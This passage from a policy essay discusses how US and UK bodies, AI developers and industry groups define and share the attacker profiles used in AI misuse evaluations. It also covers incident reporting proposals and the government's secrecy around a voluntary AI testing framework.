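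The UK's AI Security Institute has closer links to people who study real attackers. When the British government renamed it in February 2025, it said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and with the Home Office on criminal misuse. But the institute is a research body within a government department. It tests models with developers' agreement and cannot demand changes. Rosen and Covino suggest that the American centre run joint evaluations with the institute and exchange staff and information. This would at least reduce the chance that the two governments test the same model against quite different attackers.

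### Nuclear experts and Anthropic

A developer can't legally learn everything it would need to test how much a model can help with nuclear weapons. Anthropic has dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones.

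This is a clever way to use secret knowledge, because government experts can help decide what the classifier should catch without telling the company why. It also needs no description of the attacker. The classifier assesses the conversation, so a physics student and a smuggler who ask the same question should get the same treatment. That works fairly well for nuclear weapons, since few people need the dangerous details for innocent reasons. It would be harder in biology, where a vaccine researcher and a terrorist may need some of the same information, so who is asking matters much more.

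The Department of Energy writes the DBT for its own nuclear sites, so it has staff who know how to turn intelligence into an attacker description. It can impose that description on those sites, but not on an AI company that works with it voluntarily.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, is trying to spread this kind of work to more companies. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a project in which member companies and outside experts develop shared threat models, tests and protections for nuclear and radiological risks. But the Forum cannot make anyone use a shared threat model, and the model would be supposed to constrain the same companies that helped write it.

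### Getting intelligence to developers

Rosen and Covino make the most detailed proposal for giving developers threat information. They wrote it after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release publicly, but before the June order. They want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, to collect information about AI risks in one place. ODNI would contribute classified intelligence, and CAISI, as it was then called, would contribute reports from industry and outside evaluators.

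ODNI would then share what it learned with federal agencies and companies, through channels at suitable levels of classification. The playbook takes an existing critical infrastructure programme as its model. It also recommends that the NSA help developers detect threats to their systems, and proposes an exchange through which the big AI and cloud companies could detect and disrupt AI agents that carry out cyberattacks.

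These channels could supply the threat assessment for an attacker description. Much of the intelligence the playbook calls for, though, is about foreign countries' computing power, models, researchers and strategies, which ODNI would track. This would help a developer understand who might steal its model, but would be much less useful for deciding how long a lone extremist with a biology degree might keep trying. The police may know more about such people, and the playbook gives them no particular role.

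The playbook also does not specify who would decide which attackers a developer had to stop and which it could leave to others. ODNI would develop warning signs that AI was approaching a dangerous level and link them to responses such as stronger export controls, but these are tasks for the government.

Some arrangements have moved in the direction the playbook recommended. In October 2026, President Trump made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, responsible for coordinating AI policy, according to Reuters. The June order also set up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Participants share information about flaws, which a company can fix without knowing who might have exploited them, but designing a misuse evaluation requires assumptions about the attacker.

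Information also needs to go from developers to governments, because developers see attempted misuse that intelligence agencies may miss. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) proposes a reporting system based partly on American nuclear regulation. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a structured argument that the model did not threaten national security. Anything that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report within 24 hours. A government agency could investigate and require changes.

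This definition would be particularly useful if the argument specified an attacker. A developer might claim that nobody without specialist training could get past its safeguards. If it then discovered that an untrained teenager had done so, it would have to report the case even if the teenager had caused no harm. But almost any single case could be consistent with a vague claim such as "misuse is unlikely".

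Nobody has adopted Apollo's proposal. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants in May 2026. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists incident information sharing as future work, along with clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, the companies that deploy their models, and users.

### What needs to be secret?

AI testers have given several reasons for withholding details. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that their scores improve more than their abilities do. Scale therefore withheld DualChem's data. The UK's institute said in 2024 that it would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a publication might teach someone how to do harm (an information hazard) or give them the idea that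 it was worth trying (an attention hazard). It releases material from its nuclear project only after expert review.

These are good reasons to hide test questions and dangerous results, but weaker reasons to hide who the test was meant to represent. "A chemistry graduate working alone for three months" contains no questions for a model to memorise or instructions for a criminal to follow. The argument for secrecy is stronger when the description comes from intelligence. If it included a skill that only one terrorist group had, the group might realise it was being watched. A government could avoid this by publishing general traits and keeping the evidence for them secret, much as the NRC separates its public rule from its restricted documents.

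The US government has been far more secretive about its AI framework. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

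Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the records using the government's index. One is the seven-page framework, another is a draft executive order, and the other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

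The government has a reasonable case for some of this. It says the lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists, and a published threshold could let a developer tune its model to score just below it. But the government also says that releasing any part of the seven-page framework would risk grave damage to national security, whereas the NRC publishes a few hundred words about people who might attack a nuclear reactor. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government's reasons are valid.

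Protect Democracy complains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, without oversight from Congress or the public. If the framework is as voluntary as the order says, this is an exaggeration, because a company can release its model anyway. But the public can't confirm how voluntary it is without seeing the document.

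The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same objection applies to a secret attacker description. Auditors who can read the description could partly address this objection, as GAO's auditors did when they examined the NRC's DBT. Rosen and Covino want the government to accredit independent AI auditors and set standards for their access to models. These auditors could check whether a developer's tests matched a secret description, but only if the government let them read it.

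A secret description would also reach only developers the government trusts. Allen says the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code, which presumably excludes most open-weight models. The developers of those models, and most foreign developers, would have to guess which attackers the American government was worried about.
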